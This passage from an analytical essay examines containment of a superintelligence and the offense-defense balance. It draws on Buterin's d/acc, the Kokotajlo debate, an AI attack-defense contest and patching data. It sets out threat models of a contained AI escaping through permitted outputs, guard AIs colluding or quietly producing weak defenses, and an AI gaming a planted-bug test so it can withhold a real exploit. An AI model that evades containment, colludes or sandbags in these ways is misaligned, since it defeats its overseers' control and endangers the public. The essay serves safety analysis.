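Isolation leaves keepers with fewer routes to defend, and many of the remaining routes require a receiver or a careless technician. But the keepers can't remove the approved output. If one permitted message is enough to cause disaster, they have to rule out every such message, while the system needs to find only one.

With a narrow output, the keepers can win this contest. They can examine all 1,024 messages of a ten-bit channel before the system runs, which is saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's sense. Suppose instead that they can't recognize a dangerous message, and that one message in a billion is dangerous, scattered at random. The chance that the permitted messages include at least one dangerous one is about 1 in a million with ten bits, 1 in 1,000 with 20 bits and 66 percent with 30 bits. With 40 bits, they include about 1,100, and a capable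 system will probably find one. The one-in-a-billion rate is invented, but for any fixed rate, a few dozen extra bits raise the chance from near zero to near certainty. So isolation can reverse the asymmetry for narrow outputs, but for wide ones it moves the problem from the physical barriers to the content of the messages.

Developers would have strong reasons to choose wide outputs. Babcock and colleagues expect that in a race, anyone who used heavy containment, such as severe limits on output, encrypted execution or a very remote data center, would fall behind. A company that widens the output gets the extra income but shares the danger with everyone else. There is also pressure within a single project, as when developers bypass their own air gap to get around a technical problem.

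This pressure depends on competition and on what people want from the system. A government project without close rivals could limit its system to yes-or-no answers for years, and a verdict on an important theorem may be worth the wait. Babcock and colleagues think responsible researchers would probably accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. But a narrow channel rules out long answers and agents that act for their users, which provide most of the commercial value of AI.

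If the keepers eventually give in and approve an internet connection, the system doesn't have to break out. Containment has still held in the strict sense, so the outcome could be just as bad even if premise 3, that the system finds a gap before its keepers do, is false.

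## Technologies that favor the defender

If a superintelligence breaks out or its keepers let it out, the harm it does depends partly on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Premise 4 of the argument, that one use of a gap is enough and nobody can undo it, assumes the world's defenses are fixed, but some technologists want to improve them.

A technology is defense-dominant if a successful attack takes more resources than the defense that would stop it, even when both sides have the technology. Keepers could use such a technology to harden the container, for example with a tool that finds and repairs flaws in the locked room's display program before anyone can exploit them. That would count against premise 3, that the system finds a gap before its keepers do. Other people could use one to harden the world, for example with disease detectors in public buildings or unhackable controls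 for power stations. An escape would still break containment, but it would do less damage and people might have time to respond, which would count against premise 4.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of hardening the world. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect better than they destroy, without giving more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He wants the tools to work without anyone having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

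The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may be only about six years away, which would leave too little time to build the defenses. Governments would therefore also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. He would prefer to do this through legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that disables it unless three international bodies sign a permit every week.

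Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies the idea to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. If these effects multiply, together they would reduce spread by a factor of 18. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total,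 and at the lower end measles would still spread. An engineered disease might also be more contagious than measles, or spread by another route.

Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position might not start such a war if its attack could partly fail, though he doesn't claim that people would win. This deterrent would be weaker against a system that has just escaped and expects its keepers to erase it, because such a system has much less to lose.

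The defenses also work only if the AI does not already control the organizations that provide physical security, cannot hack all the defenses at once, and does not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. Buterin expects defenders to win against hacking eventually, because software developers will be able to find every bug before they release a program. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs. The keepers face such an attacker if their best bug finder is the contained system itself.

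Vitalik Buterin summarizes his preference as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better where it is feasible, but argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy.

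### No technology has a fixed balance

Scholars of international relations have argued about offense and defense for nearly fifty years, and much of their work suggests that a technology does not inherently favor either one. The Course Correct, a blog, draws on this work to criticize what it calls "naive defensive acceleration". It defines the offense-defense balance as the cost of a particular attack divided by the cost of defending against it. If seizing half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as preventing it, the ratio is 3:1 and favors the defender. The ratio might be 1:1 for seizing the whole country, because the defender has too few people to guard everywhere.

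Each country can also attack the other. Suppose the mountainous country could invade its neighbor for a sixth of what the neighbor would have to spend on defense. Multiplying the two ratios gives

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below 1, so both countries have a reason to strike first, even though one balance favors defense. The neighbor could build walls that raise the second ratio to 1:1 and the product to 3. But in the blog's example, a third country has avoided using a biological weapon because the disease might spread back across the border. The walls would remove that danger, so this defensive technology would make a biological attack more likely.

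Similarly, a bug finder can help the keepers secure the container or help the system escape from it. The comparison of first strikes also applies, because the keepers can very easily attack a contained system by switching it off, while stopping it after an escape could be far harder. The balance may therefore change abruptly when containment fails.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, reached a similar conclusion about hacking in 2017. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she compares what each side gains from an operation after subtracting that side's costs. She argues that this comparison is meaningful only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Attackers have looked strong mainly because their goals were simple and defenders managed their systems badly.

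Her main example is the Stuxnet worm. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. To sabotage a machine, attackers have to understand the physical process as well as the computer that controls it. Hackers can't copy much of that knowledge because it is in engineers' heads.

Slayton's distinction suggests that escaping is easier than taking over an economy or building a weapon. Escape is a simple goal, since any unapproved effect counts, and the other two are complicated. This is a good reason to doubt that every escape leads to disaster. But she also finds that skilled labor accounts for most of the cost on both sides. A superintelligence that has copied itself onto many computers would have plenty of skilled labor, so it might be able to mount an attack like Stuxnet at little expense. It would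 still have to learn what engineers never wrote down, by experimenting or by asking them.

### The same AI on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used 23 contests, each 15 minutes long, to test whether AI is better at attack or defense. In each contest, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own, which made 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense in total. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

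| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and keeps every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and keeps the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in (*p* = 0.019). But repairing one flaw is a weak definition of defense, since a computer may have others. Under the two stricter definitions, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.81 and 0.21). This doesn't establish that the two sides were equal, because under the strictest definition the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for the defender to a 30-point advantage for the attacker.

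Neither definition quite fits a container, because its keepers can tolerate interruptions. Ignoring service disruptions, 17 of the 46 defenders (37 percent) in the published match records repaired a flaw and had no intruder. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers where the defender repaired something and 5 of the 21 where it repaired nothing, so there is no sign that the repairs kept attackers out. The intruders may have got in before the repairs, or some computers may have had obvious flaws that both sides found.

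The defenders also had full administrator access to their own computers, while the attackers started with only a network address. A contained system starts inside the defender's computers, so this setup favored the defender more than containment would. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software the agents ran on, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repetition with longer contests, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

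### From discovery to an installed repair

Finding a software flaw helps defenders only if they then repair it. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) lists five unknowns that could decide whether AI helps attackers or defenders. One is how quickly AI can produce reliable repairs and how quickly customers install them. Schneier is less confident about repairing flaws than about finding them, because repairs require more testing and a broader understanding of the software. If AI speeds up both writing and testing repairs, he expects defenders to gain the advantage. Otherwise, attackers can keep exploiting each flaw until it is repaired.

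Data published in late 2026 show that the repairs are slow, typically taking more than a month. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. The two studies probably measure different sets of flaws and organizations.

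Attackers now exploit vulnerabilities much faster than they used to. The security company Mandiant, as cited in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), says that they took an average of seven days in 2025, compared with 63 in 2018. Some attack before a patch is released. In October 2026 a cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, four days before the official fix came out.

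A simple model shows why the ratio of the two times matters. Suppose that an attacker needs *a* days on average to exploit a flaw, that the defender needs *d* days on average to repair it, and that each side is equally likely to finish at any moment. Then

P(attacker finishes first) = *d* / (*a* + *d*)

If *a* is 7 days and *d* is 43 days, the attacker wins 86 percent of the time. As in Lohn's Delay model, speeding up both sides by the same factor changes nothing. To reduce the attacker's chance to 10 percent, the defender would have to repair the flaw in about 19 hours.

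Most organizations survive anyway because nobody attacks most flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks AI currently helps more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. But people containing a superintelligence can't count on their flaws being ignored, because their container is the system's only target.

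Unlike a business, which can't pause its attackers, keepers who learn of a flaw can pause the system so that it can't exploit the flaw while they repair it. Slow patching is therefore a minor problem for the container, provided that the keepers know about the flaw, but a serious one for the rest of the world, which can't pause a system that has escaped.

### Organizations that cannot keep up

*The vulnerabilities AI finds* reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Many defenders can't handle the volume. Help Net Security describes a survey by ProjectDiscovery, a company that makes tools for finding vulnerabilities, in which nearly half of security teams at large organizations admitted to closing or postponing reports without fully checking them. Three in four teams said their backlog had grown over the past year. Nearly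 half of respondents said AI was adding to the backlog, and just over a third said it helped them sort through it faster.

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in data on 1,293 companies, 86 to 97 percent of unrepaired serious flaws had been open for at least 90 days. These figures make repair look slower than it is, because they leave out flaws that companies fixed quickly, but they do show that old flaws pile up.

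In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call organizations with poor security "trailing-edge" and argue that the usual debate about offense and defense overlooks them. A British government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Until now, many trailing-edge organizations have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that protection by making each additional attack cheaper.

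Money alone doesn't solve the problem. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. Its staff began patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in that May and had taken the records of about 148 million Americans by the time the company shut down the application at the end of July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

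An escaped superintelligence that only needs somewhere to run could use the least secure computers it can find. If 99.9 percent of a million organizations had perfect security, 1,000 would still be open to it. Denying it any foothold requires nearly everyone to succeed, which is the security rule on a much larger scale. Protecting a short list of dangerous things, such as weapons, power grids and laboratories that make DNA, is more realistic. Buterin means this kind of target when he says the remaining bugs won't be in the systems that keep people alive.

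### When the defender is much weaker

Most of this evidence compares sides of similar ability. Balassone and colleagues gave both teams the same model. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters. He concedes that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. A superintelligence would be that far ahead of people guarding it by themselves.

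Nobody has measured how large a lead is decisive. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* suggests that a small difference in intelligence gives a very large difference in offensive power. This is a conjecture, though the tests on Britain's hardened network give it limited support, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack and GPT-6 Astra always did. Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose even if their AI were only six months behind. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years, even for the attacker. That may be true of a takeover that requires factories, but it is less reassuring if the attack is mostly hacking or persuasion.

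A weak defender should therefore prefer technologies that work without having to outthink the attacker.

| Technology | What the defender must do during an attack | Against a far more capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | Keep them running | They still work, but the attacker can avoid the air |
| Verified control software | Nothing, if the proof's assumptions hold | The proof still holds, but the attacker can look for a false assumption |
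| AI that finds and repairs bugs | Find each bug before the attacker uses it | It misses bugs that only the attacker can recognize |
| AI that detects intruders | Recognize an intrusion and react in time | The attacker may look like an ordinary user |
| AI that warns people of manipulation | Recognize the manipulation | It may be fooled along with the person it advises |

The first two technologies depend mostly on work done before the attack begins. A filter removes particles of a given size, whether they carry a virus that evolved or one that a superintelligence designed. The other three depend on how the defender's skill compares with the attacker's, so results from evenly matched opponents are weak evidence of who would win against a superintelligence.

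### Who guards the container

A weak defender could make up the difference with an AI about as capable as the attacker. But suppose the keepers use a second superintelligence to guard the first. They need some reason to believe that it won't help the prisoner or pursue goals of its own. If they contain the guard as well, they need something to check that container, and so on. If the chain ends with a system simple enough for people to understand, that system may be too weak to supervise the one above it. If it ends with a superintelligence that people have good reason to trust, they already know how to build a trustworthy one and have much less need to keep a dangerous one. (They might still need protection from a dangerous system that somebody else had built.)

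Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario's darker ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski adds that AIs would produce all the defensive technologies in the scenario, and that the best of these AIs belong to one coalition. If a technology threatened the coalition's plans, its AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

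Davidson suggested that developers could catch them by asking both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and treating a good idea that the AI left out as evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant, but accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. Keepers who built a container presumably distrust the system inside it, so the test suits them better than it suits the company in the scenario. But it can't reveal an omission that no human expert would notice.

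People might also set several untrusted systems against each other. Lukas Finnveden expects the systems to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another participant thought one of them might get a better deal from people than from its rivals. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither enforce such a deal nor trust any tool the system gave them to verify it. He includes tools that come with a mathematical proof. That seems too pessimistic when the claim is narrow and a simple, independently written checker can test it.

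Schneier lists the trustworthiness of defensive AI among the unknowns, and says there might always be a "trusting trust" problem. The phrase comes from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a program and inserts the code that does this into every new version of itself, so reading the source code doesn't reveal the back door.

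How much the keepers must trust an AI depends on what they ask it for. They can verify a bug report by reproducing the bug, but that doesn't show whether the AI has reported every bug. To test for omissions, they could plant 20 bugs and count how many it reports. An AI that randomly withheld one bug in ten would omit at least one planted bug about 88 percent of the time. But an AI that could tell planted bugs from real ones could pass the test by reporting all 20, while withholding the one real bug it meant to use.

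The problem is smaller for defenses that people finish before a superintelligence exists, using tools and AIs too weak to deceive them so thoroughly. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that more time would help for this reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the extra time. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis by the time the first cases appeared. Murphy and Stone describe the same habit in companies, which tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack.
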